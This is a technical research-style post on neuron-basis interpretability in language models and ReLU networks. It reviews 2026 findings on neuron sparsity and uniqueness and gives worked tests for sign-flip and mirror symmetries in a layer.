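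Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password cracker and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist.

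This neuron does so with a negative activation, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. The activation's sign has no meaning on its own, because negating one set of a SwiGLU neuron's incoming weights along with its outgoing weights flips the sign without changing the neuron's contribution. Reading the product of activation and output vector, as Shone and Dunlap do, removes this ambiguity, but it wouldn't remove the ambiguity of a ReLU flip, which changes the contribution itself.

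In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Tigges and colleagues wrote descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations at each step raised the loss by only 2.9%.

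That last figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and counted the neurons each one needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Even when a single neuron is easy to describe, a full account of one prediction may involve a great many neurons.

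Most of these results are about single networks, so they don't establish that the neurons are unique. A neuron can have exactly one function in one network, while another network divides that function differently among its neurons or works without it. Some of the findings are still indirectly relevant to uniqueness.

Cammarata argues against the theory that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron to save space. If they did, many different packings would work almost equally well, and a neuron's particular combination of concepts would be an accident. The combination is less arbitrary when the concepts are related. But Cammarata also trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the grouping depends on model size. A small model may have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars, so the task doesn't require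 either set of neurons.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, which are wider, sparser replacements for a layer of neurons. Many of their learned features match single neurons, and the features that vary between transcoder training runs are mostly ones that don't match a neuron. This is evidence that neurons are natural units of the model under study, but not that the same neurons would recur if we retrained the model itself, because all the transcoders being compared approximate the same fixed neurons.

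### Testing a layer for flips and symmetric copies

For a one-layer ReLU network, we can check directly whether a neuron's active side is meaningful. Suppose three neurons have products aw of (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.85). Each product has a length of about 1, as does the sum of any two, but the sum of all three is (0, 0.02). Flipping all three neurons and correcting the output bias therefore changes the output by −0.02x₂, which is at most 0.02 in size on the unit disc.

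For instance, let each neuron have a = 1 and b = −0.5, so that the output bias falls by 1.5:

| Input | Original responses | Output | Mirror responses | Output after subtracting 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 0.37, 0 | 0.37 | 0.5, 0, 1.35 | 0.35 |
| (0, −1) | 0, 0, 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.5, 1.37, 0 | 0.37 |

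If inputs are spread evenly over the disc, the root-mean-square change is 0.01, while the output has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Unless the task needs that much precision, it gives no reason to prefer these neurons to their mirror images. Their kink lines and slope jumps are still safe to report.

Before adding up products, we can check for neurons that are always active by running the data through the network and recording each neuron's lowest pre-activation. If this minimum is above zero, the neuron is linear on the data and can correct for sign flips in other neurons. In the example, a fourth neuron that is active on the whole disc could absorb the remaining 0.02x₂, or let any one of the other three flip alone. A neuron that is inactive on only 0.1% of the data works nearly as well, since the correction fails only on those inputs.

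We can test for a symmetric copy of a network without building it. We apply the suspected symmetry to held-out inputs, and to their labels if necessary, and measure the original network's loss on them. This equals the copy's loss on the untransformed data. If it is as low as the original network's loss on the same untransformed data, the copy is an equally good solution, and we can check which neurons it changes.

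Suppose an image classifier does equally well on mirror-reversed photos and has a neuron that detects left-facing dog heads. Mirroring the network's weights then gives a copy that does equally well on the original photos. If the network also has a matching neuron for right-facing heads, the copy only swaps the two. If it doesn't, the copy has a right-facing detector instead, so the direction the original neuron detects is arbitrary. This test can only find symmetries that someone thinks to check.

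Finding flippable sets is harder in a wide layer. Three neurons have 7 non-empty sets, while 3,072 neurons have about 10⁹²⁵. Even with one input and one output, deciding whether some set of products sums to exactly zero is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Splitting the neurons into two halves and looking for matching sums is faster than checking every set, but 40 neurons already require comparing two lists of about a million sums each.

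It can be much easier to prove that no flippable set exists. If some direction v has a positive inner product with every aᵢwᵢ, it also has one with the sum over any set of neurons, so that sum can't be zero. Reversing the outgoing weights of the second and third neurons in the example gives the products (1, 0), (0.5, −0.87) and (0.5, 0.85). All three have a positive first coordinate, so no set of these neurons can flip on its own. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, can quickly find such a direction or show that none exists. If none exists, partial flips may be possible with enough spare neurons, but there may still be no set of whole neurons that can flip exactly.

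To rule out approximate flips as well, we can put the products aᵢwᵢ side by side as the columns of a matrix and compute s, the smallest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The sum of any k of these products then has length at least s√k. With s = 0.3, for example, flipping four neurons leaves a sum of length at least 0.6. With one output, this works only if there are no more neurons than inputs, because otherwise s is zero. For several outputs, each column holds all the entries of aᵢwᵢᵀ, so the test can also work in layers with more neurons than inputs.
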